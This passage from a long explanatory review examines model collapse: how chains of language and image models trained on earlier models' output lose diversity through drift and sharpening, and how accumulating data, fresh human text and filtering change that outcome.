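These learners end up at their prior, without exaggerating it. The outcome changes if each learner adopts the most probable language instead of drawing one at random. Suppose each learner hears one word, and half of all words belong to both languages. A learner who hears a shared word will always choose A, the language with the higher prior. In the long run, 95% of learners speak A, whether its prior is 51% or 94%. If each learner hears two words, the figure drops to 92%. Kirby describes the same pattern in a model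 of regular and irregular word forms that he built with Dowman and Griffiths. In that model, a tiny preference for regularity had as much effect as a strong one, and the result depended on how little data each learner saw.

Experiments with people show a similar effect. In a study by Tamariz and Kirby, participants copied an abstract drawing, and each copy went to the next person. When participants could see the drawing as they copied it, the drawings changed but remained as complex as before. When they had to draw from memory, the drawings became steadily simpler, as measured by how much the image files could be compressed. Kirby, Cornish and Smith had people learn made-up words for 27 moving shapes and passed each person's answers on to the next. Within a few generations the words followed a pattern and were easy to learn, but many of the moving shapes shared a word, so the language could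 no longer express some distinctions. For example, everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge".

For a language model, the prior is everything that makes some text easier to learn than other text. In a fine-tuned model, this includes what it learned in pretraining. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use this parallel in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, where they start every generation from the same base model so that its biases serve as the prior. Fortier and colleagues found that several base models already favour river or thief metaphors in an assistant-like context. If that preference acts as a prior, a chain of such models could drift back to river metaphors even if its first training set contained a hundred different ones.

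This also explains how text can become more conformist without becoming less fluent. Correct grammar and conventional phrasing are among the easiest things for a pretrained model to learn, so moving towards the prior preserves them. Riis describes a related effect in counting models, which look for the longest run of preceding words that occurs in their data and "back off" to a shorter run if they find no match. As rare phrases vanish, these models back off more often and continue with something more generic.

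The text does not always stay fluent, however. By the twelfth generation, Le's counting model, which predicts each word from the two before it, produced "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." The model always mixes in the overall frequencies of single words, which ignore context. This probably puts words in the wrong places, and the next generation trains on the mistakes. Guo and colleagues also report that the link between sentence structure and meaning became more systematic over the first three generations and then deteriorated, so a fluent phase may not last.

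Iterated learning has an exception similar to the one for drift. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), a chain of learners can preserve any of a discrete set of languages if each training session is slightly longer than the last.

### Where real networks depart from the theory

Le tested the theory of drift directly. The counting model described above learned from 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, then trained on its own output for twelve generations. Of the rare words in the first training set (those outside the 1,000 most common), 20% were left for Darwin and 18% for Melville. The drift calculation, which had no adjustable parameters, gave the same figures and was off by at most 0.03 in any generation.

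The drift prediction was much less accurate for OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta. After ten generations of training on its own output, starting with Wikipedia text, the model kept 59% of the rare words, while drift predicted 33%. Le fine-tuned each generation from the original pretrained weights, and suggests that missing words could return from those weights. The weights did not make copying more faithful at the start, since the first generation kept 75% of the rare words, slightly less than the predicted 78%. A tiny network that Le trained from scratch to write letter by letter kept only 4% after six generations, mostly because it misspelled rare words.

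A small change to the counting model shows how words can return. Suppose the model adds a little to the count of each of the K words in its vocabulary, including those it has not seen:

probability of word i = (count of i + a) / (n + aK)

Suppose a model learns from a sample of n = 1,000 words, with a vocabulary of K = 1,000 words, and adds a = 0.1 to every word's count. A word with a count of zero then gets a probability of about 0.00009, which gives it about a 9% chance of reappearing in the next sample. Adding the same amount to every count is a simple form of Bayesian learning with a prior that treats all words alike. *Neutral evolution* (2011) credits Reali and Griffiths with showing how such learners connect iterated learning to drift.

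The added counts restore variety but not accuracy, because they give the same boost to a word that people used and a string that nobody ever used. Each generation also moves every word's expected share 9% of the way towards an equal share. After ten generations, 39% of the original difference between common and rare words would remain on average. A chain like this could keep a high diversity score while its output resembled human writing less and less.

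Gilestro found both kinds of departure in trained networks. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts but also preserved spurious items. An image generator over-produced its most common outputs, so it lost variety faster and went from thirty types of image to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro reproduced the first behaviour by adding random changes that favour a prior, and the second by adding a temperature below 1. He also warns that counting the surviving rare items makes the first kind of network seem better at preserving variety than it is.

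Networks can also produce combinations that are missing from their data. Kirby's example is "cyan pentagon", a phrase that does not occur in Google's corpus of books, although readers understand it at once. A model that counted two-word phrases would give it a probability of zero, but a network that has learned about colours and shapes separately can still produce it.

In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) worked out when such structure survives a chain of learners. They stopped training early in each generation, so no network could learn its data completely. Networks with a single layer of weights learned all patterns at the same time, lost part of each in every generation, and eventually retained nothing. Networks with more layers learned the strongest patterns first. The weak patterns faded over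 the generations, but the strong ones survived intact, and the chain could settle on a simpler language that still distinguished what it needed to. These networks are much simpler than language models. Each one also learned from its predecessor's complete output, so drift did not contribute to the loss.

Jarvis and colleagues' analysis also suggests that variety is most at risk when it can't be inferred from other examples. If objects differ in ten two-way features and each feature has its own word, a network can in principle learn all 1,024 possible descriptions from ten suitable examples, but if every object has an arbitrary name instead, the network needs all 1,024 examples. By the same logic, a model could still describe a purple bicycle after every mention of one had dropped out of its training data, but it could not work out the name of a village's first schoolteacher once that name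 had dropped out.

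## What happened when models were trained on earlier models' text?

When each generation of language models is trained on text from earlier ones, the output usually becomes less varied, but how fast this happens and what disappears first differ between experiments. In one chain of models, every sample eventually became the same expression. In others, the wording stayed varied while the text turned into nonsense. The results depend heavily on how each team sampled the text.

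### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested their theory of collapse on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then continued each block for another 64 tokens, and these continuations formed a training set of the same size for the next model. The prompts always came from the human-written articles, even when the researchers kept none of the original text for training. They ran each chain of models five times.

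The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where a lower score means better prediction. When later training sets contained no original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. (Elsewhere the article gives 34, not 20, for the model trained on real text, without explaining the difference.) The model had scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so later generations lost only part of the improvement gained from training on Wikipedia. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's data, performance declined only slightly. But these models also made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

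The first model's scores for the later models' output are better evidence about variety than perplexity on human text, which doesn't measure it. Over the generations, more of the output became highly predictable to the first model, but a growing amount was text that the first model would almost never have produced. The output was becoming more commonplace and accumulating errors at the same time.

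The best-known output of the experiment continues a passage about medieval English church towers. The first model wrote about revival architecture. By generation 5 the continuation was a list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. This shows how a small model can lose the topic and get stuck in a repeating pattern, but it is a poor example of rare ideas giving way to common ones, because the model invented the blue-tailed jackrabbit rather than repeating something common on Wikipedia.

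Beam search probably contributed to the repetition, since Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for probable text can make even a single model repeat itself endlessly. Shumailov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a strong penalty on repetition. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, and they concluded that repetition was not the cause of collapse. The test rules out repetition as the whole explanation. But a strong penalty forces a model into improbable wording, which the next model then learns, so the test doesn't show what would have happened with ordinary random sampling.

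*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment with GPT-2 that compared six sampling methods. The variety of word sequences fell over the generations with five of them. With the sixth, unaltered random sampling, variety rose but perplexity worsened. Recursive training also harmed the model in this case, but apparently by making its text more erratic rather than more uniform.

### Words, grammar and meaning

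Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They trained six generations of OPT-350M on three tasks: summarising news articles, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and writing stories from Reddit prompts. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the base model. The first learned from human examples, and each later one learned only from its predecessor's output.

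The researchers measured diversity of wording as the share of three-word sequences that were distinct (distinct-3). For grammar, they used a program to convert each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, then calculated the average distance between trees. For meaning, they used the average distance between sentence embeddings. The table gives the scores, as percentages of the maximum, for human text and for text from the first and sixth models.

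| Task | Wording | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Guo and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the decline was greatest for stories, the most creative task. Stories lost the most grammatical variety in absolute terms, but news summaries lost a larger share of theirs (74%, against 60% for stories). Abstracts lost the most variety in wording (61%) but hardly any in grammar.

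The table also separates the loss caused by a single model from the loss that built up over later generations. Stories lost 32 points in wording diversity, 26 of them at the first step, when a model trained on human stories wrote its own. Those 26 points would have been lost without any further training, because one model's stories are less varied than human ones. Each later generation removed only about one more point. For news summaries, more of the loss came later, with 13 points lost at the first step and 19 afterwards.

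This difference between the tasks may have more to do with sampling than with creativity. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3 and top-p of 0.1 for news, but 0.7 and 0.9 for stories, so sampling favored the most likely tokens much more strongly for news at every generation. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each task had its own settings.

Variety of meaning barely changed, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that synthetic data affects form more than content. But each text responded to a different human prompt, and summaries of an election and a football match will differ in meaning even if the model always gives the most predictable summary of each. The result therefore doesn't show that a chain of models would keep offering different ideas in response to one question. The researchers also noticed that sentences within a text fitted together less well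 in later generations.

The models exaggerated a common feature of the abstracts. Authors in this field often end an abstract with a link to their code or data, and by the fifth generation one sample abstract contained five links. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) similarly reports that self-training amplifies surface markers while complex sentence structure disappears.

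### More correct and less varied

In natural language, it is hard to tell whether a chain of models is getting worse or only more uniform. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, avoided this problem by using logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a program can evaluate. They generated 10,000 true expressions, trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on them from scratch, and sampled 10,000 new expressions from it at a temperature of 0.8. They then trained the next model from scratch on those samples, and continued this way for 50 generations.

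About 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and by generation 6 all of them were. Variety fell steeply over the same period, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, and by generation 39 every sample was the same expression. Counting the different expressions would have revealed the loss late, because the count held steady until about generation 10, then fell to around 400 by generation 15 and below ten by generation 21.

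The loop amplified whichever kind of expression was in the majority and did not teach the models to reason better. When Briesch and colleagues started with only false expressions, the chain moved towards entirely false output in the same way. When they started with an equal mix and ran the chain five times for ten generations, one run quickly became all true, one quickly became all false, one moved slowly towards true and two stayed balanced. Chance decided which kind gained the majority in an evenly mixed set. This amplification would be expected at a temperature of 0.8. If the temperature acted on whole expressions, an 80/20 split would reach about 99/1 after five rounds of sharpening. Because it acts on one token at a time, this estimate agrees only roughly with the observed six generations.

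Replacing the data more slowly delayed the loss. When Briesch and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training data in each generation, variety fell by 68% over 50 generations, and when they replaced a quarter, it disappeared. When the original expressions stayed in the training data, variety fell by 22% to 30%.

Image generators show a similar trade-off between quality and variety. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found that with unbiased sampling, both fell over the generations. Sampling that favoured typical, high-quality images preserved quality but made variety fall faster.

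### Groups and facts that average scores miss

As successive models lose diversity, they can also stop representing a whole group of people without any drop in the scores developers usually watch. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image generators, each on the previous one's output, along with classifiers that learned from their predecessors' labels. When they used a dataset of celebrity portraits, the share of generated faces from the minority gender group eventually fell to zero.

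Each new classifier was nearly 100% accurate when measured against the previous classifier's labels, even as accuracy on the original photographs fell. The scores against those labels looked stable because the labels changed along with the models. Not every chain lost a group. With a dataset balanced by race and gender, the images deteriorated badly but the mix of groups stayed stable.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a related effect in text. In its experiments, language models went through repeated rounds of continued pretraining on synthetic versions of short professional biographies. Disparities between demographic groups grew even when perplexity improved, and they grew most when models trained repeatedly on their own output.

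Models trained on earlier models' text may also lose factual accuracy before their writing visibly degrades. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small assistant model, on Wikipedia passages in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the text was synthetic. They tested each generation on 500 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Accuracy held steady at first, then fell while the answers remained well formed and confidently worded. With fully synthetic text, the answers eventually became incoherent. The decline began earlier when more of the text was synthetic.

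The published example only partly fits this account, because it clearly shows a confident error but not the loss of a fact that the original model got right. The question was about the alliance between two groups in ancient India, and the original model gave a wrong answer with a probability of 77%. After one generation of training, the model answered correctly. In the 50% chain it was wrong again by generation 6, and by generation 11 it gave a wrong answer a probability of 98%.

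Keisha and colleagues also found that the results depended on the prompt. When it included worked examples, performance collapsed by generation 6, but when it asked for a short answer, performance stayed above chance until about generation 8. If the models had simply lost the facts, the prompt format should have made little difference, so part of the decline probably reflects a weaker ability to follow instructions. The experiment had no chain trained only on human text, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from repeated fine-tuning on any text.

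### How fast does the loss happen?

The reported speeds of degradation differ widely. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) followed Shumailov's procedure with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, almost the same as OPT-125m. After 15 generations, sampling at a temperature of 0.8, perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 1,960, compared with the 28 that Shumailov and colleagues reported for their chain. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the teams used different starting weights and sampling methods, but the gap is so large that neither can be treated as a typical rate.

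Benati and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model also learns, during training, from its own samples drawn at a raised temperature. This stops the probabilities of rare options from shrinking towards zero. The remedy halved the final perplexity to about 980, which is still very poor. Their smaller experiments are more useful for identifying the cause. They trained an older type of neural network on three novels by Agatha Christie and Anthony Trollope, then on its own text, and kept all earlier data in the training set. Its error on other novels grew about 90 times faster at a sampling temperature of 0.7 than at 1.

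Some fast collapses may have a more mundane cause. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced them to the seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, setting a single seed for a batch of prompts gives every text the same draws. If those draws favour the word "General" at the tenth position, it appears there in many unrelated texts, and training on those texts makes it more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same draws favour "General" again, and its share grows further.

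Liu and Han separated the two ingredients in StableLM models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were distinct after three generations. The share was at least 0.98 at the start.

| Random draws | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all texts, repeated every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Same for all texts, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
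| Different for each text, repeated every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Different for each text, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination of shared and repeated draws caused the fast loss. The loss occurred in seven of the eight models Liu and Han tested, and disappeared in all seven when each text had its own seed. Released data from an experiment by Kazdan and colleagues with Gemma-2-27B contain a related pattern, in which texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each made up three quarters of one generation's output. Liu and Han did not test whether this repetition changed that study's conclusions, and they did not check other published collapses. Their explanation can't account for the OPT-125m result, because standard beam search makes no random draws.

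With separate seeds, five of the eight models changed slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their text, as measured by another model, was 1.3 to 2 times its starting value. The other three models, including two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, became incoherent. By the third generation, 93% of the texts from IBM's Granite model contained long runs of symbols. Its score for four-word variety still stayed near 1 because each piece of nonsense was different. The score is also a weak test for the five slower models, because almost every four-word sequence was already unique at the start. A chain could therefore lose many rare words without visibly changing the score.

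### From small models to large ones

Apart from Gemma-2-27B, the language models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, and some had far fewer. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, describes the evidence on the severity of collapse as fragmented, with no standard tools or measures. Because more data weakens drift but not sharpening, small experiments probably overstate drift. Liu and Han trained each generation on only 2,100 short texts, whereas a large model may train on trillions of tokens. But if developers trained on unfiltered text sampled at a low temperature, a larger corpus would not prevent the sharpening seen in the logical expressions.

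Most of these experiments also used fine-tuning, while the concern about the web is about pretraining. Le suggests that restarting each generation from the same pretrained weights may recover some rare words, but restarting doesn't stop the loss altogether. *SIGMA* (2026) reports a mild but steady contraction in the spread of embeddings over 50 generations, even though every generation began from the same base model. For one StableLM model, Liu and Han found no difference after three generations between restarting and continuing from the previous generation's weights. Briesch and colleagues trained language models from scratch, but on a language with seven symbols and an end marker, which is much simpler than web text.

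In nearly all the chains, one model learns from its own output. A real training set contains text from many models, which could help if they make different errors. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed body of text among several models and found that collapse was faster when fewer models shared it. But variety among models helps less if they tend to make the same choices. For example, ten models that all tend to use the river metaphor would push their shared training data towards it.

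Finally, these experiments mostly trained models on unfiltered text from earlier models. In practice, people choose what to publish and developers choose what to train on. How much this selection helps depends on the filter. Liu and Han's quality filter discarded half of each generation's texts, but Granite's runs of symbols still passed it. Even a perfect check for correctness would not have stopped the collapse of the logical expressions, because by the end they were all correct.

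## Does human data or filtering stop the loss?

Human text can stop a chain of models from losing all its variety if developers keep the old human text or add new human text in every generation. But human text doesn't fully cancel a steady bias towards common answers, so the models' output can remain less varied than the human writing they learn from. Filters can make synthetic text more accurate, but they may also make it less varied, depending on what they select.

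### Replacement and accumulation

In most of the chains described so far, each generation's data replaced the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, where synthetic data is added to all the earlier data, including the original set.

Their mathematical results concern linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model estimates the weights from real examples that contain random noise. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If E₁ is the first model's expected error, the error after n generations is

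replacement: E₁ × n

accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below 1.645 × E₁

Under replacement, each generation adds its noise in full. Under accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so it shifts the weights by 1/n of its noise and adds only 1/n² as much squared error as it would under replacement. The sum of the 1/n² terms approaches π²/6, or about 1.645.

Accumulation gives later models more data, but keeping the old data also matters in itself. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third scheme, in which developers discard the old data but generate a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one each time. The error after n generations is then E₁ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly but without limit. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times E₁ under replacement, 5.2 times under the third scheme and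 1.6 times under accumulation.

But the chain never gets better than its first model. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result in a related setting, where the error when data accumulates eventually rises in every generation but approaches a finite limit.

The same reasoning applies to drift in the model that counts words. With n words per generation, generation t multiplies Simpson diversity by 1 − 1/(nt²) under accumulation, compared with 1 − 1/n under replacement. For n = 100, the total loss under accumulation never exceeds 1.6%, whereas replacement removes 63% in 100 generations. Accumulation also keeps every word from the original data in the training set, but it can't add words that the original sample missed.

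Accumulation is less effective against sharpening than against noise. Suppose developers sample unlimited text at a temperature of 0.9 and add equal batches to a pool that began with a 60/40 split. The split reaches about 62/38 after ten generations and 66/34 after 100. If each generation's text replaced the previous pool, the split would reach 76/24 after ten generations, compared with roughly 20,000 under accumulation. Accumulation slows the shift but doesn't stop it, and the shift is much faster if the amount of AI text grows. If each generation doubles the size of the pool, the split reaches 76/24 after about twenty generations. The π²/6 limit applies to accumulated noise, and a consistent bias can exceed it.

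Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model generated as many stories as the original set contained. The table shows the cross-entropy loss on held-out stories from the original set, where lower is better.

| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, growing synthetic set | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
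|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 | – |

The loss fell slightly under accumulation, probably because the models trained for longer. Each model made one pass through its data, so a model with four times the data took about four times as many training steps. In a version with a fifth of the stories, the loss fell by 0.28 when models made one pass and by only 0.12 when they made three. Comparing these models with ones trained equally long on the original stories alone would show whether the synthetic stories did any harm.

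The experiment also can't show how well accumulation preserves human variety, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. Average loss is also insensitive to small changes in variety. If people choose between two words 60/40 and a model chooses 66/34, its average loss on that choice is less than 0.01 higher than if it had matched the human split.

The team's experiment with pictures of faces gives more direct evidence of a loss. Under accumulation, the image generators' error rose much more slowly than under replacement, and the faces still varied in major respects such as gender. But the generators no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories, even though they could still represent glasses well enough to reconstruct photographs of people wearing them.

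### A fixed training budget

Full accumulation requires a longer training run for each generation. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a scheme where the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a fixed-size subset. In tests on two statistical estimation problems and on language-model fine-tuning, test loss worsened slowly under this scheme, whereas replacement led to collapse in all three settings.

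Reusing some old data and adding newly collected text may be the most realistic of the schemes. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) concluded from developers' disclosures about the Llama, GPT and Phi models that developers do this. Developers have disclosed little about models released after 2023, so this evidence mostly concerns older ones.

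It is less clear whether the slow worsening ever stops. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) reports simulations of a million chains that estimated the centre of a bell curve. Over 100 generations, the variance of the estimates approached π²/6 times its starting value under full accumulation. With fixed-size subsets, it seemed to level off at a higher value, but the simulations could not rule out a continued slow rise.

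In the counting model, the loss from drift levels off. Choosing a subset adds a second random draw in each generation, which at most roughly doubles the pool's loss, to about 3% for n = 100. A word left out of one subset stays in the pool and can return in the next. Some of the decline that Kazdan and colleagues saw may therefore be an approach to a stable level, and some may come from training biases, which this calculation leaves out.

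### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these results. It found that synthetic text making up as little as 1% of the training data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

They studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. The model is again a linear regression, and the synthetic examples follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. With plenty of data,

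test error ≈ a part that shrinks as data grow + p² × M

where p is the synthetic share and M measures how far the synthetic rule is from the real one. The square arises because the fitted rule is a weighted average of the two. With 10% synthetic data it is off by 10% of the gap, and squaring this gives 1% of M. More data only make the model fit the same average more precisely.

"Strong" here means the error persists, though it can be very small. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is one ten-thousandth of M. If the noise in the data is about as large as M, the model needs roughly 10,000 examples per weight before the rest of its error falls to that level. With 10% synthetic data, 100 examples per weight are enough. Ott gives the critical share as 0.1% instead of 1%, but the formula has no threshold, so any fixed share of synthetic data leaves some error.

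Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data are poor. The pattern can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples, though the error still doesn't disappear.

The order of training may matter too. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) confirmed the floor for a model that sees real and synthetic examples in random order. The floor disappeared when the model learned from all the synthetic examples before the real ones. In that case, synthetic data affect only the starting point for training on real data, and enough real data can correct it. Both papers prove their results for linear regression, although Dohmatob and colleagues also report supporting experiments with GPT-2.

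The two sets of results are compatible because they assume different sources of error in the synthetic data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' chain, the errors come from random noise in finite samples, so larger samples in every generation reduce them too. Their π²/6 limit is therefore the better guide to drift. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the gap between real and synthetic data fixed as the dataset grows. A low sampling temperature or a bias toward typical answers creates such a gap, which collecting more output doesn't correct, so their formula is the better guide to sharpening.

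### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. (Rylan Schaeffer also led the later reply to the Artificial Hivemind study.)

Three of the definitions describe collapse as a rise in average error on real data. The rise is catastrophic in one, of any size in another, and without limit over the generations in the third. A fourth definition, used by Dohmatob and colleagues, is a change in how much models gain from more data. The other four describe changes in the output: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole groups of examples disappear or blur together, the tail of the distribution disappears, or the models begin to produce things with no basis in the original data.

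Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators on accumulating data, and a standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Under either definition, the graph can't show whether some kinds of faces went missing.

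*Position* applies the same criticism to Shumailov and colleagues' OPT-125m experiment. Perplexity levelled off, so that chain of models did not collapse if the term means that error grows without limit, but it did if the term means that models produce output with no basis in the original data.

An average over many chains can also mislead, as the variance did in the section on drift. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer trains one chain, and proposes defining collapse by the probability that the chain's final model is far from the truth. In the paper's experiment, diversity disappears with probability 1.

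Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average error will not grow without limit in realistic conditions, because developers don't delete the internet between models. They do expect some loss of the tail, but say nobody knows how much or how fast. They also note that researchers had connected the different data schemes to average error, but not to the other kinds of collapse.

One of Schaeffer and colleagues' arguments is too reassuring. In the counting model, the expected number of generations until one item takes over is proportional to the amount of data times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But Seddik and colleagues' analysis implies that the relevant amount of data for a phrase is the number of times it occurs, which may be only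 100. The calculation also leaves out sharpening. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that total collapse is the extreme case and that diversity losses come earlier.

### How much fresh human text is enough?

So far, the original data have been the only human source. In practice people keep writing, so each generation can include new human text. Suppose each of the n items in a training set comes from people with probability m and from the previous model otherwise, and developers discard older data. If only drift acts on the chain, its average Simpson diversity settles at this fraction of the human level:

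(1 − 1/n) × (1 − (1 − m)²) / [1 − (1 − 1/n) × (1 − m)²]

The term (1 − m)² is the chance that two randomly chosen items both come from the previous model. The table compares this with sharpening in a chain with unlimited samples and a temperature of 0.9, where people split 60/40 between two words.

| Human share of each generation's data | Simpson diversity left, drift only, n = 100 | Where the 60/40 split settles, sharpening only |
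|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100/0 |
| 1% | 66% | 99/1 |
| 10% | 95% | 81/19 |
| 50% | 99% | 61/39 |

A little human text prevents much of the diversity loss from drift. In the second row, each training set contains one human word on average, and the chain still keeps two thirds of its diversity. The number of human items matters more than their share, so with n = 10,000 the same 1% would preserve 99.5%. Human text can also bring back lost words. If 100 of 1,000 words come from people, a lost word that makes up 0.1% of human text has a 9.5% chance of returning in each generation.

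The last column doesn't improve with more data. With 10% human text, the split stops at 81/19, where the human text offsets the sharpening. The human text prevents total collapse, but that choice still loses more than a third of its original Simpson diversity. If the human share is below 1 minus the temperature, even two words that people use equally often drift apart, because a small chance lead grows. At a temperature of 0.7 with 10% human text, such a pair ends up at about 93/7, and chance determines which word becomes more common.

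Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is generally considered irreversible. This is true of a closed chain, where a lost word can't come back. But in the mixing example, a chain that had lost all but one word would recover to the levels in the table once developers added human text.

Some recent claims about small amounts of human data sound stronger. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported in June that even tiny amounts might prevent AI from degrading itself. A proof published in November shows what such a claim can require. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied chains that accumulate all their data and can't tell human items from synthetic ones. They proved that the estimates converge to the true distribution exactly when this sum is infinite:

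Σ (human share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data so far)

With equal batches, the second factor is about 1/t in generation t. Any fixed human share passes the test, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. A shrinking share can also pass if it shrinks slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/ln t, but a share that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t fails.

The proof assumes that the human data follow a fixed bell curve and that developers sample from each model without altering its probabilities, so there is no sharpening. With a temperature of 0.9 and 10% human text in each new batch, the accumulated pool would still end up at 81/19, but much more slowly.

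Convergence can also be extremely slow. Turgeman and Tirer show that the estimated average improves as fast as possible if people produce more than half of each batch, and more slowly otherwise. For a human share h below one half, their setup implies that the squared error shrinks roughly as t^(−2h) over t generations. Halving the squared error therefore takes 32 times as many generations with 10% human data, and about a quadrillion times as many with 1%. Their experiments with a small image generator broadly agree with the theory. They conclude that detecting and removing synthetic data is still worthwhile, even though a tiny human share is enough for convergence in the limit.

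Seddik and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion with their token-counting model. They found that keeping each new model close to the original distribution requires limiting the amount of synthetic text, not just adding human data.

### Filters and human choices

Removing AI text is one way to raise the human share, and even an imperfect detector can make a large difference. Suppose people wrote 10% of the new text, and a detector removes 72% of the AI text and 1% of the human text, roughly the rates of the detector in the section on the web. The human share then rises to 28%, and the split in the mixing example settles near 64/36 instead of 81/19. This assumes the detector misses ordinary and unusual AI text equally often. If it mainly misses AI text that resembles common human prose, the benefit would be smaller.

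Xie and Hu also list watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a model leaves in its output so that a program can recognise the text later. Watermarks help only with text from models whose developers use them.

Developers can also keep only the best synthetic text. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, and a check passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 97% of the selected answers are right. If the check passes all correct solutions equally often, their relative shares stay the same, so the selection doesn't reduce the variety among them.

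Checking solutions can reduce diversity if the check rejects unusual correct solutions more often than conventional ones. Suppose an unusual method accounts for 20% of correct solutions, and the check passes only half of those but 95% of the conventional ones. After one round of training and checking, the unusual method's share falls to 12%, and after five rounds it falls to 1%. As with the logical expressions, an accuracy test would not reveal the loss.

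Selection by taste can narrow output even without any mistakes. Suppose people publish whichever of two model outputs they prefer, and the next model trains on what they publish. If the river metaphor starts at 60% and people choose it over the thief in 60% of comparisons, its share rises to 93% in ten generations. If they prefer the thief equally strongly, its share rises from 40% to 84% over the same period. Curation therefore favours the option people prefer even when it starts out rare, whereas sharpening always favours the more common one.

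Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated selection in curated loops moves the output towards whatever the curators most prefer. Fresh human text limits the effect. With 10% human text in each generation, the river in this example would settle at about 84%, and the preferred thief at about 74%.

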